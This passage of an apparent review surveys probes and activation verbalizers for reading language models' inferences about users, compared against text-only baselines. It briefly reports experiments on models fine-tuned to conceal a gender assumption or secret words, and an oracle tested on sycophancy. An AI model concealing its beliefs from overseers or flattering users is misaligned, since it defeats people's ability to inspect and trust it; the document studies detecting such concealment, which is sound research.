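*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, a 2026 paper from largely the same group as Neplenbroek and colleagues' study, trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B using real users' conversations, labeled with the users' self-reported attributes. The data included 8,011 conversations from PRISM and 26,521 from a second collection. The probes read the last token's activations at every layer.

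Nearly all the probes beat the baselines in some later layers, but their scores were low. The best macro-F1 was around 0.40 with all groups included and around 0.70 with two equally common groups, where guessing gives 0.50. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to decode. The paper concludes that the models do not clearly represent these attributes in linear form.

However, the labels here are true attributes, and a single conversation may not reveal them. On five of seven attributes, even Kimi K2.6, which read the text itself, did no better than always guessing the most common group. A low probe score could mean that the probed model inferred nothing, or that it guessed confidently but was often wrong. Distinguishing these would require comparing the probe with the model's revealed belief, which the paper doesn't do. Still, the results suggest that readings above 90% on role-played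 or templated conversations are weak evidence of how much a probe could learn about an ordinary user.

Some probes also score very high on indirect cues. According to *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) reported an AUC of up to 0.995 for gender, race and socioeconomic status, mainly in the middle layers. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a score this high is evidence about the model only if a classifier that sees just the words of the conversations can't reach a similar one.

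*It's How You Ask* (2026) describes a cue that a probe can detect but the model doesn't seem to use. The study used requests to Llama 3.2 3B signed with male or female first names, and trained probes on the activations averaged over all tokens. The probes' accuracy in predicting the name's gender peaked at 0.717 in layer 5 of 28 and stayed between 0.61 and 0.68 in most layers. The names didn't affect the model's outputs, but gender-associated wording did. A probe that predicted "female" from the name would match the intended label but wrongly suggest that the model was treating the user as a woman.

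The low accuracy is a little strange, because a list of common first names would probably identify the gender of most of the names. One possible reason is the averaging over tokens, since the name is only a small part of each message. The probes for both names and wording scored at chance at the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up its tokens, although an average over the tokens should still reveal which words occurred. The probes may therefore have missed information that was present.

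### Nationality and expertise

There is much less evidence for these two attributes. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) notes that researchers have probed nationality far less than grammar or meaning. It probes for a nationality that the researchers assign to the model as a persona while it writes academic text. If the model has been told to write as a Brazilian academic, for example, a successful probe wouldn't show that it can infer that a user is Brazilian.

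The closest measures for users record regions rather than countries, so they would not distinguish a Korean user from a Japanese one. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* includes the regions where a PRISM user was born and where they live. Holmov and colleagues include the user's continent, but they report probe scores averaged over all 13 attributes.

The nearest equivalents to expertise are a PRISM user's familiarity with language models and Holmov and colleagues' "reasoning complexity", which runs from simple to sophisticated. Neither measures expertise in a subject, since someone can reason in a sophisticated way about wine and know nothing about routers.

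Neplenbroek and colleagues' design would suit expertise well. A researcher could train a probe on messages that state the user's expertise ("I'm a network engineer" or "I know nothing about networks") and apply it to the two wifi messages that differ only in vocabulary. The "no information" examples should be complete requests for help with no sign of expertise, so that the probe doesn't just learn to recognise greetings. The probe might also detect networking expertise whenever "access point" appears, whoever says it, so one test message should attribute the phrase to someone else, such as a technician whose advice the user is repeating.

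## What do decoders that answer in words find?

To read networking expertise from the wifi messages with a probe, a researcher would first have to collect messages labelled for it, and the probe could output nothing else. A verbalizer can take a new question without new training. Most current verbalizers descend from LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) defined as the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. They adapted their training method from models that learn to answer questions about images, replacing the image with activations.

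### How a LatentQA decoder works

The decoder is a second copy of the subject model, which the researcher trains to answer questions about activations. Once it is trained, reading a conversation takes four steps:

1. Run the conversation through the subject model and save the activations at the chosen tokens, usually from a middle layer.
2. Write a prompt for the decoder that starts with one placeholder token, such as "?", for each saved token.
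3. Add a question after the placeholders, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"
4. Run the decoder on this prompt, overwrite its own activations at the placeholders with the saved ones, and let it write an answer.

The decoder never receives the conversation as text. Its answer has to come from the saved activations, the question and its own general knowledge.

An untrained copy does this badly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that untrained copies scored near chance on seven classification tasks, although they suspect that the format of the prompt was partly to blame. Training uses examples that consist of activations $h$, a question $q$ and a correct answer with tokens $r_1,\dots,r_T$. It minimizes

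$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(r_t\mid r_1,\dots,r_{t-1},q,h)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the next token of the answer. The subject model stays fixed. Most of the decoder does too, because researchers usually train only a small addition to each weight matrix (a technique called LoRA). For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, which has about 16.8 million entries, the addition in Choi and colleagues' decoder has 131,072.

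A correct answer lowers this loss however the decoder produces it. If the activations encode the word "kimchi" and the correct answer is South Korea, the decoder can lower its loss by detecting the word and using the information it already has about Korean food. Whether it learns to do this depends on the training examples.

Pan and colleagues' examples are mostly about the assistant rather than the user. As Karvonen and colleagues describe them, a system prompt gives the assistant a personality, such as a pirate's, and the questions are about things like its tone. Some of the activations come from the system prompt, so the decoder is trained partly to recover the prompt's text from its activations.

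### Choi and colleagues' decoder for user attributes

Choi and colleagues trained LatentQA decoders to read user attributes from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The training conversations came from the filtered version of SynthSys. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice questions about each conversation, along with the answers. This produced about 490,000 question-answer pairs for the 8B decoder and 707,000 for the 70B decoder.

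The decoder receives activations only from the user's question, such as the one about daily calories. The question is worded the same whether the user exercises daily or monthly, so the decoder has to find a trace that the system prompt left in the activations.

Choi and colleagues tried copying a single middle layer into the decoder's input layer, and copying every layer into the matching decoder layer. Neither method was clearly better for reading, but they differ when a researcher uses the decoder to steer the model.

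Choi and colleagues left six of the 80 attributes out of the decoder's training to test it on attributes it had never seen: gender, age group, religious affiliation, geographic region, employment status and marital status. Some of the remaining 74 seem closely related to these. For example, the paper mentions continent, and a decoder that can name a user's continent has most of what it needs to name the region, so gender is probably a cleaner test than region.

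At test time, they put a multiple-choice question to the decoder and started its reply with "The answer is". They took the probabilities of the option letters and averaged them over several wordings and orders. They compared the result with two ways of asking the subject model directly, an open question ("What gender do you think I am?") and a multiple-choice one. This is how the 8B decoder did without training on the six attributes:

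| Test conversations | What counts as correct | Decoder compared with an open direct question |
|---|---|---|
| SynthSys, six held-out attributes | Revealed belief | Similar or better |
| SelfDescribe, gender | Revealed belief | Similar or better |
| SelfDescribe, country, occupation and religion | Revealed belief | Worse |
| PRISM, gender | Revealed belief | Better |
| PRISM, other attributes | Survey answer | Similar or better |

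Multiple-choice direct questions were a stronger baseline and often did well, especially on attributes other than gender. So if a user mentions kimchi jjigae, a developer working with the 8B model could probably find out which country the model infers just by asking it. Direct questions work less well for gender because the model is less likely to name it. On PRISM, the decoder matched users' survey answers about gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for a direct question. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief about gender 73% of the time.

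An accuracy of 61% for gender is modest, since guessing gets about half right. But even Kimi K2.6 struggled to infer gender from the text of such conversations, so a much higher score against the survey answers would have been surprising.

### The 70B result on gender

Choi and colleagues found that the 70B decoder was generally more accurate than the 8B one, though filtering meant the two were tested on different conversations. On gender, the 70B decoder was at least as accurate as direct questions in all three collections. The largest gap was on PRISM, where the decoder's accuracy was 0.47, compared with 0.26 for the open question and 0.06 for the multiple-choice one.

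The decoder's lead over the model is less impressive than it looks, because a coin toss would match the survey answers about as often as the decoder did. The comparison mainly shows that the decoder gives an answer where the model doesn't. For example, a hypothetical model that names a gender in 40% of conversations and is right in 65% of those would score 0.26 overall, but it would be more accurate than the decoder on the conversations where it answered. Scoring those conversations separately would show whether the decoder infers gender more accurately or just names one more often.

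The decoder may still have read the model correctly. If the 70B model often guesses wrong about its users, even a perfect readout of its guesses would score badly against the survey. Choi and colleagues had no revealed belief from this model to compare with the decoder's answers.

Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable, but two models are weak evidence for that. The more specific explanation is that the two models were trained differently to handle sensitive questions. Choi and colleagues also suggest that the 8B model answers so readily because its fine-tuning didn't teach it to refuse well enough.

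### Does the decoder beat probes, and does its training data matter?

A decoder trained on all 80 attributes outperformed linear probes trained on the same SynthSys conversations. On the PRISM attributes other than gender, it even outperformed probes trained on PRISM. Choi and colleagues see this as a reason not to train a separate probe for every attribute, because the probes adapted poorly to a new format.

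The comparison is uneven, though, because the decoder reads every token of a user message, while the probes read only five tokens at a single layer. Those five are the fixed markers that open the assistant's turn, used because a probe needs an input of constant length. Some of the decoder's advantage may therefore come from the extra tokens rather than from answering in words. Giving the decoder the same five tokens would show how much.

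Choi and colleagues also trained a decoder on Pan and colleagues' general data, which includes no examples made for reading user attributes. This decoder did about as well as their own on PRISM and a bit worse on SynthSys. On SelfDescribe, it was close to perfect.

However, a decoder may score well on SelfDescribe without reading the model's picture of its user. The decoder receives the activations for the user's self-description, so if it was trained to recover text, it can detect "kimchi" and answer "South Korea". The test has no conflict cases to penalize this.

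The filter also matters for training. Decoders trained on unfiltered SynthSys data read attributes about as well as those trained on filtered data, or worse, and their accuracy often fell as training went on. The result doesn't show whether the cause was labels that the subject model's behaviour contradicts or badly written questions.

### The wifi pair as an illustration

Suppose a researcher gives this kind of decoder the activations for "What should I try first?", the question that ends both wifi messages. The question to the decoder is "What does the assistant assume about how much this user knows about home networking?" Suppose also that the subject model's replies to unrelated follow-ups skip the basics after the technician's message and explain them after the layman's. These are invented answers to the technician's version:

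| Decoder's answer | Assessment |
|---|---|
| The assistant assumes the user knows the basic terms. | Faithful, because the follow-up replies skip the basics |
| The user has a technical problem and wants clear advice. | Vague, because it fits both versions and most support requests |
| The user is a network engineer who runs an office network. | Partly invented, unless the replies also assume this job and workplace |
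| The user mentioned an access point. | Correct about the text, but not an answer about the user |

Now suppose the follow-up replies are the same after both messages. The first answer in the table is then wrong, although it sounds just as sensible. A faithful decoder would answer that the assistant hasn't assumed any particular level of knowledge.

Choi and colleagues' decoder had little chance to learn to answer "no assumption", because their filter removed the conversations in which the subject model assumed nothing. Adding some of those conversations back, with "no assumption" as the correct answer, would be a simple improvement.

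### Activation Oracles

Karvonen and colleagues trained more general verbalizers, which they call Activation Oracles, for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. The main training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- 600,000 ask the oracle to predict the text just before or after the tokens whose activations it receives.
- 336,000 ask yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
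- 64,000 come from Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts.

For the open models, they add the saved activations to the oracle's own instead of overwriting them. If $h$ is the oracle's activation list at a placeholder and $v$ is the saved one, the new list is

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $v$ and sets its length to 1, and multiplying by $\lVert h\rVert$ makes the result as long as $h$. This gives saved activations from different layers a consistent size.

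Their test of user gender uses the fine-tuned models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, which assume the user's gender and conceal that assumption. The oracle named the assumed gender with 0.970 accuracy from the whole prompt and 0.995 from the prompt's last ten tokens. This shows that an oracle can read a model's assumption about the user. Nothing in the conversation implied the gender, however, so the test doesn't show whether an oracle can read an assumption that the model inferred from a hint.

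The oracle had also been trained on gender, since one of its yes/no tasks was to judge whether a short biography was about a man. That training wasn't essential, because an oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' data reached 91%. But the same training setup reached only 65% with the second-best learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each training step).

Another of their tests comes closer to nationality. They invented 100 people, each with a name, a country, a favourite food and other preferences, then shuffled the attributes so they no longer matched the names. In one example, Ahmed Hassan changes from an Egyptian who likes koshari to an Italian who likes jollof rice. They fine-tuned models on 500 texts about each person and gave the oracle those models' activations from the sentence "My name is Ahmed Hassan".

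An oracle that relied on the name would answer "Egypt" and be wrong. Averaged over the attributes, the oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. This is decent evidence that the oracles can read something a model has learned that isn't in the text. But the success rates are low, given that the fine-tuned open models themselves answered open-ended questions about these people correctly more than 80% of the time. It would be useful to know how many of the wrong answers were the country the name suggests.

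Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and aren't trained to express uncertainty. In 2026, Bauer and colleagues tried to fix this and the related problem of vagueness. Their most effective change was to the questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the first part's text but may be answerable from the first part's activations.

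With this and three smaller changes, the overall score on AObench rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for being specific rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low.

It isn't clear whether these gains carry over to implied user attributes, but the new kind of question would suit them. A researcher could give the oracle activations from the end of the layman's wifi message and ask whether the reply to a follow-up will explain what an IP address is. The researcher could then check the oracle's answer against the subject model's actual reply, without having to decide in advance what "wifi box" implies.

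### Predictive Concept Decoders

The verbalizers so far give no indication of what in the activations led to an answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* adds a step that makes this partly visible. An encoder turns the activations $a$ at each token into a short list of active concepts, and the decoder receives only what that list contains:

$$a'=W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b)$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b$ give each of 32,768 concepts a score. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ converts the resulting scores back into a list of activations for the decoder. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. A separate automated process describes each concept in words, based on the texts that activate it most.

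The encoder and decoder first learned together to predict how passages of web text continue. The decoder then trained on 78 of the 80 SynthSys attributes for Llama 3.1 8B, with gender and age held out for testing. When the first stage used at least 36 million tokens, the decoder read the two held-out attributes about as accurately as an ordinary LatentQA decoder. This is a good result for such a narrow channel, but some of the test conversations state the attribute outright, including one that contains the text "Known detail: user = woman".

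The concept lists show how hard the checking can be. In that example, the relevant concepts concern the word "gender" and words such as "her", "girl" and "she", which fit the answer "female". In an example with a male user, the relevant concepts are the men's names "Jeff" and "Luis". These fit the answer "male", but a person who saw only the list might not guess that it was about the user's gender.

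A matching concept can also be weak support for the decoder's answer. The decoder's answers suggested that Llama refused harmful requests partly because of legal liability, and a concept related to legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. But the concept's description also includes tokens like the full stop, so it might be active for many harmless requests too. Cue pairs can control for this, because a concept that is active after both wifi messages can't explain why the decoder outputs "expert" for only one of them.

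### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder doesn't need labelled answers for its main training. An autoencoder learns to compress its input and rebuild it from the compressed version. In this one, a model called the verbalizer describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

This removes one source of echoes, because no training label links kimchi to South Korea, but echoes are still possible. If the activations after a mention of kimchi resemble those for Korean topics in general, the phrase "a Korean user" may help reconstruct them even when the subject model has inferred nothing about the user. A description can also contain a false detail without making the reconstruction much worse.

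The main evidence about users is the case of the Russian replies. Nobody had to think of asking about the user's first language, which is an advantage over a decoder that only answers questions. But this is a single investigation and doesn't measure accuracy on a set of conversations. A description of the wifi message could also leave out the user's expertise even if the model represented it.

### How do words compare with probes?

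The clearest advantage of verbalizers is the range of attributes they can decode. Choi and colleagues' decoder could read gender without any training examples about gender, whereas a probe would need conversations labelled by gender. Asking a verbalizer an open question can also reveal an attribute that the researcher hadn't thought of.

The published accuracies provide little evidence about this second advantage, because Choi and colleagues scored every reading with a multiple-choice question, and the gender test for Activation Oracles also allowed only two answers. Used this way, a verbalizer performs the same task as a probe, and the list of options keeps it from adding a job or an age that nobody asked about.

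Free answers are harder to score. A judge has to decide whether "comfortable with technical terms" means "expert", and the sampling adds noise. Suppose that 7 of 10 answers for the technician's message imply an expert, and 3 of 10 for the layman's. The shift is 0.4, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{10}+\frac{0.3\times0.7}{10}}\approx0.20$$

With 100 answers for each version, the standard error falls to about 0.06. Reading the probabilities of fixed options avoids this noise. It also helps when a decoder tends to give the same answer. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle asked to detect sycophancy usually answered "No", so its accuracy was at chance level (0.50). But the probability it gave to "Yes" separated the two classes fairly well (AUC 0.83).

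Another way to deal with invented details is to sample several answers and keep only what most of them agree on. In a test where the oracle had to name a secret word, Bauer and colleagues required 80% agreement among ten samples. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four-fifths of the items. The method should help with random inventions, like the office network in the wifi example, but it won't help much with echoes, because a decoder that associates "access point" with experts is likely to do so in all ten samples.

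The choice of tokens involves a trade-off, especially for verbalizers. Karvonen and colleagues trained mostly on single-token inputs for their yes/no tasks, because an oracle that receives a whole text can often solve them by reconstructing the text's words. But fewer tokens carry less of what the model has computed. On a question about why a model was about to revise its reasoning, Bauer and colleagues' graders gave an oracle 1.26 out of 5 when it received one token and 2.10 when it received the last 50. For the wifi pair, reading only the shared final question makes it harder to recover "access point", but may miss a real inference about the user.

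A researcher who has one attribute in mind and enough labelled conversations has little reason to prefer a verbalizer over a linear probe. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on several narrow tasks about models' reasoning, and the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

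## How much of the readout can the words alone explain?

A decoder that outputs "expert" for the technician's wifi message may be relying only on the words "access point", which it would first have to recover from the activations. Recovering words from activations is fairly easy. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reconstruct a text from the activations that Llama 3.1 8B computed for it at layer 15. The reconstructions were close to the original when the trained model received every token's activations, and less accurate when it received only one token's. So before crediting the subject model with an inference, we need to know how well a reader can infer the same attribute from the words alone.

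### Counting words in role-played chats

In an October 2026 preprint, Garg, an independent researcher, measured this for the probes behind Chen and colleagues' dashboard. Garg counted the single words, pairs of adjacent words and short character sequences in each role-played conversation, then trained a linear classifier on the counts. The classifier uses no language model, so it has no prior knowledge of what the words mean. It trains on 80% of the conversations and is scored on the rest, which gives these text floors:

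| Accuracy | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' reading probe | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Text floor, whole conversation | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 95% interval of that floor | 0.97–0.99 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Text floor, user's turns only | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Text floor, trained and tested on LLaMa2Chat's conversations | 0.93 | 0.77 | no data | 0.97 |
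| Text floor, trained on GPT-3.5's and tested on LLaMa2Chat's | 0.88 | 0.76 | no data | 0.90 |

Every reading probe falls within the floor's interval, and every control probe falls below the floor. Dropping the assistant's replies hardly changes the floor, so the cues are in the role-played user's messages.

The floor is lower when one language model wrote the training conversations and the other wrote the test conversations. Garg concludes that part of the cue is the writing model's style rather than the attribute. This is plausible for age and socioeconomic status, but for gender the classifier reached only 0.77 even when trained on LLaMa2Chat's own conversations. The cross-model score of 0.76 therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to detect gender in LLaMa2Chat's conversations.

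Chen and colleagues' published figures give the probes' accuracy only on the pooled conversations, so we can't compare it with that of word counts on this split. If a gender probe trained on GPT-3.5's conversations still reached 0.94 on LLaMa2Chat's, where word counts reach 0.76, the wording alone would no longer explain the probe's accuracy well.

Small differences in accuracy between the probes and the floors mean little, whichever is higher. Chen and colleagues chose the best layer and reported its accuracy using the same conversations, which slightly inflates the probes' scores. The test sets probably differ too, since Garg's release has at least 2,900 conversations per attribute, while Chen and colleagues describe 2,400 for gender.

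None of this shows that LLaMa2Chat lacks a user model. The role-players had instructions to make the attribute show, so a probe could read it from the model's activations whether or not the model inferred it. Garg writes that the accuracies "can neither establish nor rule out that the model internally represents the user's attributes".

### The normalised score

Garg proposes to report how much of the available room above the floor a probe covers:

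$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the full input, and Garg calls the gap between ceiling and floor the *headroom*. A score of 0 means that the probe does no better than the simple classifier, and 1 means that it extracts everything the input allows. Nobody knows the ceiling for the role-played chats, so Garg sets it to 1. For gender, this gives

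$$U=\frac{0.94-0.92}{1-0.92}=\frac{0.02}{0.08}=0.25$$

Garg reports a score of 0.27, from the unrounded figures. The score is too unstable to conclude that the probe finds about a quarter of what word counts miss. It would be 0.45 if the true floor were 0.89, the lower end of its interval, and 0 if the floor were 0.94, the upper end. The difference of 0.02 amounts to about ten of the 480 conversations that Chen and colleagues used to test the gender probe.

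The instability comes from dividing by a small number. Dividing by 0.08 multiplies any error in the probe's accuracy by 12.5, whereas a floor of 0.50 would only double it. The score also depends on the assumed ceiling. If some conversations were ambiguous and the best possible accuracy were 0.96, the gender score would be 0.50. Scores can also fall far below zero, as with the control probe for education, which gets −1.17. Garg therefore relies on the plain comparison of accuracies for these four attributes.

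The score is much more useful when the floor is low. Garg also rescored published probes that detect whether a statement is true. Their developers had trained some of them on comparisons of numbers and tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The wording of the number comparisons didn't help with the translations, so the floor was 0.49. The probes reached 0.97, a normalised score of 0.94.

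The baseline accuracy from words alone should also be low for Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes, because a word-count classifier would be trained on their introductions, which would not include "miso soup".

A readout can have little room to improve on a baseline that uses only the words. In role-played chats, that baseline already scores close to the best achievable result. Real chats such as PRISM's may also leave little room because the best achievable result may be barely above the baseline, since even Kimi K2.6 could rarely infer the users' attributes from the text.

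### What do the older controls rule out?

Researchers who probed language models for grammar had a related worry, that the probe itself might learn the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this with a *control task*, which keeps the inputs and replaces the labels with random ones. (Chen and colleagues' "control probes" are unrelated and are named for controlling the model.) The real task was to name each word's part of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary received one of the 45 labels at random and kept it in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label.

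*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, an older language model, the results were:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The small network was as accurate as the linear probe, but it could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

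For nationality, a researcher could assign each dish to a random country, so that kimchi always means Brazil and baguettes always mean Korea. A probe that learned these random pairings as easily as the real ones would be doing little more than memorizing which dish goes with which country. But even a highly selective probe, one that learned the real pairings much more easily, might only show that the activations group Korean dishes together. It wouldn't show that the subject model takes the user to be Korean, or how well the words alone would predict nationality.

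Researchers also disagree about how to interpret selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on a random-label version of the part-of-speech task. That score suggested the method was unselective, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode a random label. Each label depends only on the word, which activations usually encode, so a good score may reflect information in the activations rather than the flexibility of the probe.

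A newer shuffled-label control is more directly useful for implied attributes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which intermediate states in a model's reasoning would lead to a successful answer. Success rates vary with position, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only usable clue. All 50 real probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

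For gender, a researcher could shuffle the labels among conversations on the same topic. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn that users who discuss clothing design are mostly labelled "female", but it couldn't learn how users differ within that topic. If a probe trained on the original labels did no better, topic would explain its score.

*Conditional probing* deals with the words more directly. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline, such as simple word features, and another on the baseline and the activations together. The gain is

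$$\text{Perf}([B;h])-\text{Perf}([B;0])$$

where $B$ is the baseline, $h$ is the activations, and the zeros fill the place of the missing activations.

Giving a probe both the words and the activations can find information that comparing separate probes misses. Suppose that the words reveal the user's gender in 80 of 100 conversations, and the activations reveal it only in the other 20. With random guesses for the rest, a probe on the words alone would get 90 right and a probe on the activations alone would get 60. Subtracting the first score from the second gives −30 points, which wrongly suggests that the activations add nothing. A probe with both would get all 100 right, 10 points more than with the words alone. Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this in RoBERTa, another language model. Part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but what faded was information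 that the word embeddings already provide.

Activations can't contain more information than the text, but Hewitt and colleagues argue that they can make more of it usable. An encrypted document and its decrypted version contain the same information about the document's topic, but a simple classifier can use only the decrypted one. Similarly, a language model may turn "Shibuya Crossing" into something that a linear probe can recognise as Japan.

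A conditional gain therefore rules out the possibility that the probe only repeats information the baseline already captures. But the gain could still come from the topic of the conversation rather than the user, since a model also has to combine words to identify that a conversation is about an expensive car.

The gain also depends on the data. Garg tested small models that combine the results of several studies, and their gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the data changed. The available gain had also fallen, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the models still captured about 95% of it. A smaller gain on subtle conversations could likewise occur because those conversations leave less to gain, rather than because the user model is poorer.

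### Text-only baselines for verbalizers

Word counts are too weak a baseline for a verbalizer, because a verbalizer is a language model and can already link kimchi to Korea. A fairer baseline is a language model with similar knowledge that is given only the text. Li and colleagues made this comparison for untrained verbalizers and for LatentQA decoders trained on the general data of Pan and colleagues. They took their questions from six tasks that earlier papers had used to show that verbalizers work, such as naming a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a dish's country of origin.

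These are the accuracies with Llama 3.1 8B, with the averages calculated from the six reported scores:

| Method | Country of a dish | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder, reading activations | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Llama, reading the text | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Llama, reading text reconstructed from activations | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The last row is a particular problem for the decoder, because a system that recovered the text from the activations and then answered from its own knowledge would do just as well. It would do better on dishes, the task closest to inferring nationality from kimchi. These tests can't establish whether the decoder works this way.

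The decoder did beat the text reader at naming athletes' sports, 0.84 to 0.76. Li and colleagues note that the scoring favours decoders in general, because it counts only the first 20 tokens of a response and ordinary models often take longer to state the answer.

Li and colleagues also used invented people to separate the decoder's knowledge from the subject model's. When the subject model had learned facts that suited the people's names, the decoder gave the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a model that read only the question. After they shuffled the facts among the people, the decoder's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the subject model had learned. At least for this decoder, many of the errors seem to come from what a name suggests.

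In another test, the decoder had learned about a set of fictional people unknown to the subject model. A faithful decoder would have had nothing to report, but this one gave the answers from its own training 27% of the time, averaged over six attributes. When the subject model had also learned about such people, the decoder was right only about 24% of the time. Each attribute had ten or fewer possible values, so guessing accounts for some of both figures, but the subject model's knowledge appears to have made little difference.

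Li and colleagues tested only models of about 8 billion parameters, and their decoders hadn't been trained on user attributes. Still, later work found the same problem in Activation Oracles. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to *text inversion*, where the oracle paraphrases text it has recovered from the activations, and others to the oracle's own knowledge.

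*Faithful Activation Verbalization* trains a decoder to reconstruct the text and has a separate language model answer questions about the reconstruction. This makes invented details easier to catch, but even a faithful copy of the wifi message would not show what the subject model assumed about the sender.

Choi and colleagues had already made a comparison similar to Li and colleagues' for user attributes. Asking the subject model directly about its user is a kind of text-only baseline, since the model answers from the conversation without anyone reading its activations. But this is a poor baseline for gender, because the model often declines to name one. A better baseline would present the conversation to another copy of the model as someone else's and measure the probabilities it assigns to "male" and "female", even if it would decline to answer.

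### Can a verbalizer find more than the text?

Some results are hard to explain by text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles recovered facts and assumptions that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that weren't in the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a cleaner test, using three copies of one model that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal different secret words. All three copies processed the same text, so the text alone could not distinguish them, but the verbalizer, which had trained only on the original model, gave a different answer for each.

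Bauer and colleagues found a smaller advantage in a model that had not been fine-tuned to hold a secret. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning, the oracle that received the activations from the last 50 tokens scored higher than Qwen3-8B did when it answered from the full text, but the oracle's score was still low.

Verbalizers can sometimes find more than the text contains, but this depends heavily on the question. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that a reader of activations can outperform a reader of the transcript only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. The wifi transcript is enough to establish that the user wrote "access point", but not whether Llama will treat that user as an expert, because this also depends on Llama. A verbalizer therefore has a much better chance of beating a text reader if the researcher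 scores both against the revealed belief rather than the intended label.

Denamganaï also tested how well a natural language autoencoder's descriptions distinguish between similar claims. The autoencoder's second half rebuilt an activation from each candidate description, and the rebuilt activations were compared with the original. The true description gave the closest match in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but only 60.2% of the time against a copy with one false claim. The second result is not clearly better than chance, because it comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 points. If claims about users behave similarly, changing "a network engineer" to "a carpenter" in a description might barely affect the reconstruction, and the training would do little to keep the correct occupation.

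### What cue pairs add, and why they still need a floor

A classifier can't use topic, politeness or the writer's style to tell the two versions of a cue pair apart, but it can use all three in role-played chats. Pairs also expose words that a verbalizer produces regardless of its input. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which uses similar models with secret words, "book" appeared in 40% of the outputs for Qwen2.5-7B models with a different secret word.

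But the cue itself remains, and if "access point" appears in both the training and the test pairs, a word-count classifier can separate the versions perfectly, leaving no room for the readout to do better. A researcher can avoid this by keeping some cues out of training, for example by training on the networking vocabulary and the day spent installing servers, then testing on the birthday present. A word-count classifier trained without "managed switch" or "cast-iron pan" should score about 0.50.

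Suppose a linear probe scores 0.90 on those new cues, a normalised score of 0.80. The probe contains no information about switches beyond its training examples, so the link between a managed switch and networking expertise must come from the subject model's activations. The same 0.90 from a verbalizer is weaker evidence, because the verbalizer may itself contain information about managed switches. A language model given the text would probably recognise nearly every cue, so a verbalizer may be unable to score any higher on the intended label.

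The classifier that sets the floor also has to read all the text that could have influenced the activations. Both wifi messages end with "What should I try first?", so a classifier that reads only those words is right exactly half the time. That floor would be misleadingly low, because the activations at those words can still carry information from "access point" earlier in the message.

Scoring against the revealed belief restores some headroom. Suppose that the subject model treats the technician as more of an expert in 60 of 100 pairs, and treats both users alike in the other 40. A text reader that always expects a difference is right about 60 pairs. So is a verbalizer that only echoes the stereotype. A verbalizer that gets 90 right has a normalised score of

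$$\frac{0.90-0.60}{1-0.60}=0.75$$

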